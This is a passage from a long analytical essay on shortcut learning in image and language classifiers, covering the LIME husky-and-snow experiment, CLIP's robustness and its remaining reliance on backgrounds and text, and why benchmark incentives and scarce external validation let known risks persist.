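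A team might also do better than one person. If each of three members independently had a 12 in 27 chance of mentioning the background, at least one would mention it 83% of the time. But colleagues with the same training may overlook the same things, and the team would still have to work out which of several suspicions was right.

Because there were only 27 students, the 12 who mentioned snow before seeing the explanations are compatible with a true rate between about 28% and 63%. The rise to 25 afterwards is too large to be chance, but the explanations may not account for all of it. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and being asked the same questions twice may have made some students think harder.

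People who notice a shortcut don't always reject the model. Of the 27 students, 25 mentioned the background and three trusted the classifier at the end, so at least one did both. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) similarly report in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

### Repeating the test with separate groups

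*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with a similar set of photographs and 242 people recruited online. Each person saw one type of explanation or none. To check whether any heatmap would make people pay more attention, one group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of each picture and had nothing to do with the model.

Participants studied five pictures with the model's answers and then predicted its answers to seven new ones, without explanations. They did this three times. The model was wrong on half of the pictures, so someone who named the actual animal each time would score about 50%.

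In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment to test their method, which blurs parts of a picture to find which ones support the internal features behind an answer. The table gives the share of correct predictions in the last of the three rounds.

| What participants had seen | Colin and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62.9% | 70.3% |
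| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 61.4% | 70.0% |
| Least helpful real method | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| Most helpful real method | 84.1% | 91.0% |

If people who had worked out the background rule always predicted correctly and everyone else guessed, the scores without explanations imply that only about 26% of people had found the rule in the first experiment and 41% in the second, even though they had seen fifteen examples and many of the model's mistakes. This rough calculation suggests that the students' 12 out of 27 was not unusually low.

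Good explanations clearly helped, and this supports the main conclusion of the 2016 experiment. But only three of the six methods that Colin and colleagues tested were significantly better than no explanation. The two established methods in the later experiment did about as well as no explanation or worse, averaged over the three rounds.

### When nobody mentions the cue

Participants in these experiments knew they were supposed to work out the model's rule. Developers who think their model is fine have less reason to look for one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to judge models that classify dogs by breed. About half had trained a machine-learning model before.

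Some of the models were sound. Others relied on a planted signal so strongly that adding it to a picture of another breed would change the answer to the associated breed more than 85% of the time. The researchers warned one group of participants that models might rely on such signals, and told the other group nothing. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

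| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had neither a warning nor an explanation rated the faulty model as highly as the sound one. A warning alone did not help people reject the faulty model. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores gave it a median rating below the middle of the scale.

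Concept scores measure how much a model's answer depends on a feature the user has chosen to test, such as a pattern of stripes, so someone has to suspect that feature first. Heatmaps require less prior suspicion but can wrongly suggest that a model relies on a cue. In other tests by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps often highlighted a planted tag even when the model wasn't using it. The researchers concluded that explanations can confirm a model's reliance on a visible cue if the user already has that cue in mind.

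*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It evaluates these explanations by comparing models that rely on a spurious signal with models that don't, but a developer with a single suspect model usually has no unaffected model to compare it with.

Cues that are only sometimes present are harder to spot than the snow was. Sixt and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two kinds of cartoon animal by the position of their legs. Colour helped only when that position was ambiguous. In their first study, 43 people viewed pictures sorted by the network's answer and confidence, then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network's answer. While 86% answered correctly about the legs, only 49% did about colour. In an earlier pilot, *Two4Two* (2021), 43% of 30 people identified one planted bias and 47%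 identified the other.

The question named colour, so these people did not have to think of it themselves. Many who missed it had expected a relevant cue to fit every picture, so they dismissed colour when they saw blue animals of both kinds. The same reasoning would lead people to dismiss the horse tag, because most of the horse pictures lacked it.

People can also miss cues in real data. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on 20 Newsgroups and still did not notice the serious problems in the data.

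More information can also make people less suspicious. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Participants had the same task of noticing an undisclosed cue, although the researchers wrote this rule and the model didn't learn it. Of the 28 people who saw eight candidates with the predictions and little else, 12 raised a problem with race or gender. None of the experiment's 83 participants stated the full rule.

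Another group also saw the model's accuracy, charts of each candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. This information was accurate but did not help to reveal the rule. That group agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the other participants, and trusted it more than the group that saw the least. The model's advertised accuracy of 93.7% was lower than the 94.8% anyone could get by predicting that everybody would pass.

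In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), charts showing the size and direction of each input's influence had the opposite effect. They moderately improved people's understanding of biased models and slightly reduced their trust.

### How the demonstration became an accident

By 9 June 2017, the year after the paper appeared, Evgeniy Nikolaychuk was describing the snow classifier as a network that had learned the wrong thing. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes this version, corrects it using the original paper, and notes that it resembles the tank story.

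The roboticist Peter Haas went further in his TEDx talk *The real reason to be afraid of Artificial Intelligence*. His employer, Brown University's Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative, reported the talk in a notice dated 26 February 2018, *Peter Haas spoke at TEDxDirigo on The Real Reason to Be Afraid*. In his version, the researchers wondered why the program had mistaken one husky for a wolf, and "had no idea this was happening" until they made it explain its decision. In fact, they had chosen the snow before training the program. Haas used the story to argue that even developers don't know what their systems are doing, then criticised software that judges use in sentencing.

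Some research on shortcuts also repeats the version in which the snow cue was accidental. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a study in which people look for spurious cues. The study's instructions call the snow classifier a "classic example" and state that most of the training pictures of wolves "happened to include snowy scenes". Even Adebayo and colleagues, who study planted cues, describe the 2016 work as revealing Inception's reliance on snow, without mentioning that the researchers had planted the snow cue.

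Unlike the tank story, this one has a source that anyone can check, and a single sentence in the paper makes clear that the classifier's flaw was part of an experiment. People still came to retell it as an accident, perhaps because that makes a better warning.

Because the researchers planted the snow deliberately, the classifier is not evidence that experts missed something obvious, or that even experts cannot foresee these failures. The same paper does mention an accidental case. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for 20 Newsgroups that would not work on other text.

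## The belief that scale and learned representations would remove the problem

The snow classifier was trained on only 20 photographs. A network trained on millions of varied photographs might be expected to rely on the dog's features, because its training data would include huskies in snow. Some researchers thought large datasets and learned features would solve much of the problem in this way. The second premise of the argument that shortcuts were foreseeable is that nobody had good reason to think deep networks were exempt. If these researchers did have good reason, the statisticians' old knowledge was not enough to predict what deep networks would do.

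### What the optimists wrote

In 2009 Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, advised language researchers to gather more data instead of designing more elaborate models. At Google, where they worked, simple counts of word sequences from the web had beaten complicated grammatical rules. They also described a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. It did poorly with thousands of pictures to draw on and quite well with millions.

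Halevy and colleagues made one argument that bears on shortcuts, although they didn't discuss shortcuts themselves. People translate documents every day, so the web already contains a huge record of the task a translation program has to perform. Such training data resemble the conditions of use, and a correlation that holds in both does little harm. But Halevy and colleagues distrusted abstract learned representations, which they thought hard to learn and to check, so it would be wrong to quote them as predicting that deep networks would avoid shortcuts.

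Bengio, Courville and Vincent came closer to that prediction in *Representation Learning* (2012). They pointed out that a photograph results from several interacting factors, such as the light, the shapes of objects and their materials. They wanted networks to "disentangle" these factors and represent each one separately, and they believed that "vast quantities of unlabeled examples" would make this possible. The resulting representations should be "significantly more robust" to the variety in natural data. Bengio wrote in *Deep Learning of Representations: Looking Forward* (2013) that anyone who could identify and separate the factors "would have almost solved the learning problem".

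These were hopes about a research programme, and Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was still an open question how to turn the goal into a training procedure. Even success would not have ruled out shortcuts. Bengio and colleagues recommended keeping as much information as practical, because nobody knows in advance which factors a later task will need. An ideal representation of a cow in a pasture would therefore record both the cow and the grass, and a classifier trained on it could still use the grass. The earlier calculation with two cues assumed that the cues were already separate, and the best predictor still used the shortcut.

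### Branwen's reasons

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen asks whether a 2017 convolutional network could mistake brightness for tanks, and guesses that it could, but that this would be much less likely than in the 1960s.

Part of the reason is how developers prepare pictures. They commonly standardise the pixel values, which tends to remove differences in overall brightness. They also train on altered copies of each picture (data augmentation), which might be shifted, cropped, recoloured, brightened or darkened. If a network is trained on both bright and dark copies of every tank picture, brightness is little help in finding tanks. This argument holds for brightness, but augmentation breaks only the correlations that the alterations happen to disturb, so darkening a photograph of a wolf in snow leaves the snow, which a network may use to identify wolves.

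Branwen also argues that convolutional networks are built to respond more to edges and small patterns than to averages over the whole picture. This makes them less likely to rely on overall brightness, but it doesn't stop them from relying on fur or a copyright tag, which are made of edges and small patterns.

The argument from variety is more ambitious. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and over a million pictures, taken by many people with many cameras. A shortcut that works for one class will rarely work for hundreds of others, so Branwen expects training to gradually eliminate shortcuts and leave more general ways of recognising things.

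*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) gives a reason for doubt. The researchers added random noise to ImageNet pictures of loggerhead turtles, but only in a part of the background that they had identified as a misleading cue.

| Network | Correct on the original pictures | Correct with noise in the background |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 23.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 89.2% | 53.8% |
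| ViT-B32 | 76.9% | 46.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B32 | 84.6% | 30.8% |

The turtles are one example, and noise can hurt a network's performance in ways other than hiding a cue. Still, all four networks did much worse even though the noise was not aimed at the turtle. A large network apparently has enough capacity to learn a shortcut that helps with only one class in a thousand.

Pretraining is another of Branwen's reasons. Developers seldom train a network from scratch, and instead fine-tune one, which means taking a network already trained on ImageNet and training it a little further on their own pictures. Such a network starts with useful features, so it is less likely to rely on a crude one. In 2017 Henderson and Rothe tested a pretrained network on a picture of a tank. Hiding the sky made little difference to the result, but hiding the treads had a larger effect.

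Branwen's own list of real failures includes a counterexample from a competition to identify fish in photographs taken on fishing boats. Gidi Shperber used a pretrained network and seemed to have solved the problem almost immediately, but the network then failed on the competition's validation pictures. The boat on which a photograph was taken was a good clue to the kind of fish in it. The snow classifier also used pretrained features.

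Finally, Branwen expected developers to notice if a network was detecting brightness instead of tanks, because its heatmap would highlight nothing in particular and it would be useless at outlining the tank. That is probably true of brightness, but the specialists who examined the aeroplane network with heatmaps missed its reliance on padding for three years. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that people still often discover such problems by chance or intuition.

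Branwen adds that the problem tends to limit itself, because the mistakes a system makes in use become new training examples. This works if somebody discovers the mistakes and retrains the model.

### Which correlations average out

Much of this case depends on varied data breaking accidental correlations, and simple arithmetic shows when they do. Suppose a dataset combines $K$ sources of equal size, with the same mix of labels and the same frequency of some cue. In source $i$, the correlation between cue and label is $\mu+e_i$. All the sources share $\mu$, while $e_i$ is a quirk of that source, zero on average and with standard deviation $\sigma$. The correlation in the combined data is

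$$\mu+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}e_i.$$

If the quirks are independent, the second term has a typical size of $\sigma/\sqrt K$. With $\sigma=0.3$, combining 100 sources reduces it to 0.03. The shared part $\mu$ doesn't change with the number of sources. A large enough collection averages out one photographer's habit of photographing tanks at noon, but the correlation between boats and water remains.

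Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that opportunities for shortcuts "are by no means disappearing" as datasets grow by orders of magnitude. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Gardner and colleagues that systematic biases in how people label text make spurious correlations more pronounced in larger datasets.

Combining sources can also create a cue if the sources differ in their mix of labels, as happened when Zech's team pooled X-rays from two hospitals.

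Larger datasets contain more exceptions to a spurious correlation. If one cow photograph in a thousand shows a beach, a collection of 1,000 cow photographs has about one such picture, and a collection of a million has about a thousand. A thousand exceptions might change what a network learns even if a single one would not.

### Better models on new data

Pretrained language models seem to benefit in this way. Lifu Tu and colleagues reported in 2020 that these models resist misleading cues because they generalise well from a few counterexamples. When counterexamples were very scarce, the pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

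Ravuru and Srivastava made a closer comparison, using two language models with nearly the same design, BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa had already learned from about ten times as much text when both were trained on language inference, the sentence-pair task that Gururangan's team had studied. In the training data for that task, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, which makes it a useful cue for predicting the label.

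The researchers had one language model propose spurious cues and checked statistically that each was correlated with a label. A language model then rewrote examples to remove a cue without changing the logical relation between the sentences. If this lowered the classifier's confidence in the label associated with the cue, the classifier had been relying on it. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues, and RoBERTa still relied on six. RoBERTa did not rely on cues for contradiction that BERT used. The models' training also differed in other ways, so RoBERTa's extra training text may not account for the whole improvement.

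Results from image classifiers were also encouraging. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new ImageNet pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new pictures fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of models was almost unchanged. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues found that models' accuracy on familiar data also closely tracked their accuracy on several kinds of changed data, including satellite images and camera-trap pictures from new sites. The relationship was much weaker for tissue slides from different hospitals.

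These results help anyone choosing between models, because a model that scored better on familiar data usually scored better elsewhere too. They are weaker evidence that shortcuts were going away. If every model loses 12 points on new pictures, the ranking stays the same, but the better models lose as much as the worse ones. Recht's new pictures also came from the same kind of source as the old ones, so a cue such as water around boats would have worked on both.

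### CLIP

The best evidence for the optimists came from OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It introduced CLIP, a model that learned to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. CLIP can do zero-shot classification, which means it can classify a picture without training on labelled examples of the task. It does this by comparing the picture with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog".

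CLIP and ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet's labels, both classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP got 60.2% right and ResNet-101 got 25.2%. Sketches have no fur and usually no pasture, so CLIP must have depended on such cues much less than ResNet-101 did.

CLIP's advantage comes only in small part from training on pictures, such as sketches, that closely resemble the test pictures. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed such pictures from a training set of 200 million, leaving sets about as unlike the test pictures as ImageNet is. CLIP models trained on these reduced sets lost some accuracy, and the largest relative loss was 11.08%, on the sketches.

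However, CLIP's robustness was easy to lose. With 16 labelled examples of each ImageNet class, a simple classifier built on CLIP's features matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust on changed data. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which compared 89 models, likewise found that robustness dropped significantly when a final layer was trained on ImageNet on top of CLIP's unchanged features. Good representations were not enough, because training on ImageNet's labels favoured different uses of the same features.

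Backgrounds still affected zero-shot CLIP. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested it on pictures that combine a bird with a land or water background. CLIP classified waterbirds correctly 88.3% of the time on water and 70.1% on land. For land birds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

### Polar bears on grass

Most of the tests that CLIP did well on were designed to expose the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet. Wang, Lin and Chen (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argued that such tests might miss CLIP's own shortcuts, and built a test called CounterAnimal to look for them. It uses photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings. Each kind appears in common and less common surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass.

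CLIP models' performance dropped notably on the unusual backgrounds, more than that of networks trained on ImageNet. The comparison is not quite fair, because Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model's failures to choose the pairs of backgrounds. This biases the test against CLIP, just as tests built around ImageNet networks' failures are biased in its favour. But larger CLIP models, and those trained on better data, did better even on this test.

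The project's web page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, also offers a theoretical explanation, in which CLIP learns to match backgrounds with captions once the two are strongly enough correlated. The task of matching pictures to captions includes no signal that the word "bear" refers to the bear and not to the snow.

Two later studies question how much of the drop comes from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) confirmed that every CLIP model in the original study lost more than 5 percentage points. Its method, OCCAM, isolates the animal from its surroundings before classifying it. Some models lost nearly as much with OCCAM as without it, around 10 points for one and 6 for another, so the background can't be the whole cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drop to differences in viewpoint and size, and to confusion between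 similar species. For example, a polar bear photographed on grass may also be further away, or at an angle that makes it look like another species of bear.

CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP's accuracy depends on where people photograph an animal, but it probably overstates CLIP's reliance on the background itself.

### Text, people and sharp pixels

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that models pretrained without labels still acquire misleading cues and pass them on to whatever people build on them. Such pretraining might seem safer because a model can't learn a cue for a label it never sees.

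A model of this kind represents a picture $x$ by a list of features $\Phi_k(x)$ and treats two pictures as similar if

$$y=\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

is large. Kauffmann and colleagues traced this sum back to pairs of patches, one from each picture, to find out what made the pictures similar. They needed no labels to do this and did not have to guess a cue first.

The researchers built a COVID-19 classifier on features from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on medical images. They used a large collection of older NIH X-rays, all without COVID-19, and a small mixed collection from GitHub. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over patients with and without COVID-19, was 88.6%. But all its false alarms came from the GitHub images, where it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19. In the two pairs of COVID-19 X-rays that the researchers illustrate, the similarity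 came from writing on the images.

The test included only 25 healthy GitHub patients, so the true rate of false alarms for such patients could be anywhere from about 23% to 59%. The composition of the test set is more informative. It had 70 sick patients, all from GitHub, and 70 healthy ones, 45 of them from the NIH. A rule that labeled every GitHub image COVID-19 and every NIH image healthy would be right about all the sick patients and 45 of the 70 healthy ones, for an average of 82.1%. The pretrained features scored 6.5 points higher than this rule, which uses only the source of the image.

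The team then tested more general models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn without labels by matching altered versions of the same picture. The tests used two groups of ImageNet classes, trucks and fish. One test added a logo to every truck picture, and the other used only fish pictures with people in them, balanced across classes.

| Features from | Trucks | Trucks with a logo | Fish | Fish with people |
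|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary labelled training | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

CLIP relied on a logo that appears on pictures of garbage trucks, while the other models mostly ignored it. On the fish pictures, SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the people rather than the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the learning methods. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching different crops of one picture, and a person in the middle is easy to match. Branwen counted on augmentation to remove superficial cues, but here it made one more useful. CLIP also learned from different pictures than the other two, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

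CLIP's attention to writing clearly comes from training on captions that repeat the text in pictures. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) examined LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion pictures with captions. Around half of the pictures contained text, and around 30% of the words in the captions also appeared in the pictures. Reading the text is a very effective way to match such pictures with their captions, and training on more pictures of the same sort would only reinforce it. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resists spurious visual cues better than simple classifiers trained on labels, but copes significantly worse with text in pictures. Larger versions of CLIP did better on both.

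Software can still introduce cues too. Kauffmann and colleagues tested systems that learn from photographs of products without defects and then look for defective ones. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, a simple system that compares pixels missed 26% of the defects instead of 4%, because it had depended on fine detail that the new method smoothed away. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated system built on pretrained features, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. When they blurred the pictures slightly first, its score rose to 0.96.

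### Fire hydrants in warehouses

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, have learned from far more text and images than the networks Branwen had in mind. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they still depend on context. For each kind of object, GPT-4 proposed up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road with a fire hydrant. A separate program ranked real photographs by how clearly they contained each proposed thing. The researchers then asked the models, in three wordings, whether the object was in the picture, and compared their answers for photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking.

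GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in the COCO collection 88.0% of the time with the most influential cue present and 67.6% without it. In pictures without the object, the cue made the model 26 times as likely to report the object. Llama 3.2 recognised hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. Adding a warning about the misleading cue to the question did not help much.

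These figures probably overstate the effect somewhat. The researchers kept the cue with the largest gap for each object, and the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. The gaps were still larger than random rankings would produce. Ravuru and Srivastava also object that comparing photographs that happen to have a cue with photographs that don't shows only a correlation. A hydrant in a warehouse, for example, might be smaller or partly hidden. People also use context. Geirhos and colleagues note that we react faster to objects in their usual places, though we are much less likely than networks to misidentify them elsewhere.

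The newest model Hosseini and colleagues tested, Qwen-3.5-9B from 2026, is small by current standards. They found substantial gaps in every model but warn against using their figures to compare models. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, which could have smaller gaps or different ones.

### Was it reasonable to expect a cure?

Scale weakened many shortcuts. In larger and more varied image collections, a single photographer's habits have less influence, and there are enough exceptions to spurious correlations for a good model to learn from. CLIP's strong results on sketches are hard to explain otherwise. Scale did much less to weaken shortcuts based on correlations that hold nearly everywhere, such as those between animals and their habitats, or on cues that the training task rewards, such as writing in a captioned picture.

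In 2012 it was reasonable to hope that scale and learned representations would remove the problem. A deep network had just cut the best error rate on ImageNet from 26.1% to 15.3%, and learned representations had won two contests in 2011 on transferring knowledge between tasks. These results justified pursuing the research, but models still needed to be tested on other people's data, since Torralba and Efros had already reported that classifiers trained on ImageNet did much worse on other collections.

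By 2017 there was evidence that deep networks had not completely removed the problem. Sturm, for example, had found one that relied on tempo. Branwen did not claim otherwise, and accepted that biased data surely ruin some systems. Branwen's narrower claim, that a carefully trained network would be unlikely to mistake brightness for tanks, still looks right.

The second premise therefore holds, with a qualification. Researchers had good reason to expect deep networks to avoid some of the crude shortcuts in the old stories, but not to think them immune to shortcut learning. They could also have checked this easily. Shperber's network would have had much less impressive results on photographs from a boat that had supplied none of its training data.

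## Why known risks changed little in practice

Despite warnings about dataset bias, few people who trained classifiers ran even simple tests, such as holding back all the photographs from one boat. There are several plausible explanations. Models that relied on shortcuts scored well on held-out test data, and high scores helped researchers publish. Data from a second source were hard to get, and tools for seeing which cues a model used were developed late. The warnings appeared in other fields and were too vague to act on. Mistakes also did little harm, because few models were used outside the laboratory.

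All seven explanations can be partly true, but they predict different things. If the price of data was the main obstacle, people should have tested more widely wherever a second dataset was free. If the problem was that the warnings stayed in the fields that issued them, those fields should have done much better.

### A test that shortcut models pass

Bill Highleyman was splitting his data into training and test sets for a doctoral project around 1959, according to remarks by Ben Recht that Gwern Branwen reposted. The method has hardly changed since. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls it "one simple trick" in which developers may do anything they like with the training set, and the resulting models are ranked on the test set.

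Testing a model on held-out data from the same dataset reveals memorisation, the failure that machine learning students are taught to look for. Models that rely on shortcuts do well on this test, so the results give their developers no reason to worry.

Music research is a well-documented case of people inferring too much from evaluation scores. In 2002 Tzanetakis and Cook found that their systems labelled genres better than chance and, as Sturm recounts, concluded that the features they had used "provide some information about musical genre". Two years later Gouyon and colleagues judged descriptions of rhythm by how well they predicted genre, because they considered this more objective than asking people. In its first ten years, the annual MIREX evaluation ranked thousands of systems by how well they agreed with a dataset's labels. The scores were correct and everyone could check them, but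 they didn't measure whether a system was responding to the music in any useful sense.

Researchers continued to blame overfitting for a long time. In 2021, the review *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging* criticized many studies for not testing their models on outside data, and described the danger as overfitting. It recommended test sets of "previously unseen data" that represent the target population. A random held-out set already consists of unseen data, so only matching the target population protects against shortcuts.

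This explains why developers felt safe, but it is a poor explanation for those who had read the warnings. The assumption that test data come from the same distribution as training data was already well known, and the PASCAL organisers had offered a second test set from new sources in 2005. Bell and Wang add that the habit of testing on the same distribution was hard to break because researchers typically investigate spurious correlations only when a test set exposes the failures they cause. Few people see the need for an out-of-distribution test until they have seen a failure that only such a test would expose.

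### What publication rewarded

Government funders brought benchmarks into machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, a period of disappointment and shrinking budgets, to find out what their grants were achieving. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) lists good reasons why the practice spread. Laboratories that can't afford to build a dataset can use someone else's, and researchers can quickly tell which method is ahead by comparing a single agreed score.

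To find out how far researchers had converged on the same data, Koch and colleagues analysed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks from the online catalogue Papers With Code. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If $x_i$ is the number of times papers used dataset $i$, $n$ is the number of datasets and $\bar x$ is the average number of uses, then

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar x}.$$

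Koch and colleagues multiplied the Gini coefficient by $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of datasets, to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if papers used a task's five datasets 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 times, the corrected coefficient would be 0.60, which was also the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for each task's size and age, they estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though more slowly in language research.

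Researchers often borrowed datasets from other tasks even when datasets made for their own task were available. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use had been made for that task. Yet in more than half of the tasks, at least 57.8% of the papers used a dataset designed for another task. In more than half of computer vision tasks, at least 71.9% did. Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

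When so many papers share a few datasets, a misleading cue in one dataset can raise scores across a whole field. A researcher who removes the cue will usually report a lower score than competitors who leave it in, as Ribeiro's team would have with their cleaned newsgroup classifier. Koch and colleagues note that other critics had already argued that the need for record scores made new ideas harder to publish.

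The study is limited as evidence about shortcuts. A high Gini coefficient does not show that anyone ignored a known problem, and Koch and colleagues consider some concentration necessary and healthy, since a community has to study a benchmark closely to learn whether it measures anything. The catalogue also covers few papers from before 2015. The papers used about 1.8 datasets each on average, but a second dataset adds little protection against shortcuts when researchers train and test separately on each one, as they often do, because this gives them two i.i.d. tests instead of an external one.

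People inside the field had complained about these incentives for decades. In *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), Kiri Wagstaff criticised a "hyper-focus" on benchmark datasets and quoted a 1992 complaint by Jaime Carbonell, then editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, that researchers measured accuracy on the standard datasets "without regard to performance on a larger external task". Koch and colleagues cite other calls for more thorough evaluation, including a 2018 paper by D. Sculley and others on pace, progress and empirical rigour. The same year, *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning*, a workshop at NIPS, one of the largest conferences, invited papers on bad practices that the field should no longer accept.

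Such complaints don't change what an individual researcher gains by pursuing the next record. Someone who found a shortcut in a published model also had no obvious place to report it. *Position* (2025) pointed out that machine-learning conferences still had no official mechanism for critiques of published work, and proposed a special track for them.

Torralba and Efros, Ribeiro's team and Gururangan's team published their findings at leading conferences. Critical work could succeed if it came with a new method or a surprising result, but routine checks of other people's models had neither.

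### The price of a second dataset

Medicine has the best records of how often models were tested externally. Kim, Jang and colleagues, in *Design Characteristics of Studies Reporting the Performance of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, searched two databases for studies of programs that diagnose disease from medical images. Of the 516 they found that were published between 1 January and 17 August 2018, 31 (6%) had done external validation. That count includes some studies that tested a model on later patients at the same hospital, so it overstates how often models were tested elsewhere. Only 15 of the 31 used outside data from more than one institution, and only four collected the outside data prospectively, from new patients according to a plan made beforehand.

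Liu and colleagues found a much higher share in *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019). They reviewed 82 studies published from 2012 to June 2019, and 25 had tested a model on outside data. But they included only studies that compared deep networks with health professionals, and those studies were probably more ambitious than most. Smaller reviews of single conditions, such as *Artificial Intelligence for the Prediction and Early Diagnosis of Pancreatic Cancer* and *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis*, found similar shares.

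| What the review covered | Studies | With external validation |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from images, January to August 2018 | 516 | 6% |
| Deep networks compared with professionals, 2012 to 2019 | 82 | 30% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 30 | 33% |
| Bone fractures | 40 | 27.5% |

Most of the 30 pancreatic cancer studies may have skipped external tests because medical data are expensive to collect and label, and hospitals seldom share them. Twenty-six of the studies used data that were not public. Matching up the review's lists of studies shows that eight of those 26 still ran an external test, as did two of the four that used public data. Four studies are too few to tell whether public data would have made external tests more common.

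Cost also can't explain why practice changed little where the data were free. The Indiana X-rays were public, vision researchers had a dozen open collections to choose from, and researchers with camera-trap pictures could have held back some of their own sites for testing. The price of data was a real obstacle for many medical teams but a minor one for researchers working with ordinary photographs.

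Kim and colleagues partly excuse the studies they counted, because most tested whether a technique could work at all, and external validation would be excessive for that purpose. Problems arise when readers take such a study as proof that a program is ready for patients.

### Tools that came late

Layer-wise relevance propagation dates from 2015 and LIME from 2016, so before then developers had few ways to see which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction. This lack of tools mattered, because researchers found the horse tag and Dietterich's bubbles only by using heatmaps.

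But Pfungst in 1904 and Zhang's team in the mid-2000s exposed misleading cues without such tools. Sturm proposed adapting Pfungst's approach to music systems. An experimenter can't ask a system how it recognises a waltz and can only play it sounds. For one system Sturm studied, each input was ten seconds of sound, or 220,500 numbers. The experimenter can still change one property of the sound at a time and see whether the output changes.

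Experiments like these require someone to suspect a cue first, so the late arrival of attribution methods helps explain why particular cues went unnoticed for so long. Testing a model on data from other sources requires no special tool, however, so the delay does not explain why so few people did it.

### Warnings in other fields

The argument that shortcuts were foreseeable depends on practitioners having had access to the warnings. If they failed to act because the warnings came from other fields, epidemiologists and medical statisticians should have behaved differently, since they had known about confounding and the spectrum effect for decades.

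The researchers best placed to know that a risk model may fail elsewhere usually had not checked. In *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (2015), Siontis and colleagues followed up 127 newly published models for predicting patients' risks. They found an external validation for only 32 (25%), and one by entirely different researchers for 22 (17% of the 127). The models usually performed worse on outside data, with a median change in AUC of −0.05. Of the 32 models, 19 lost at least 0.03 and none gained that much.

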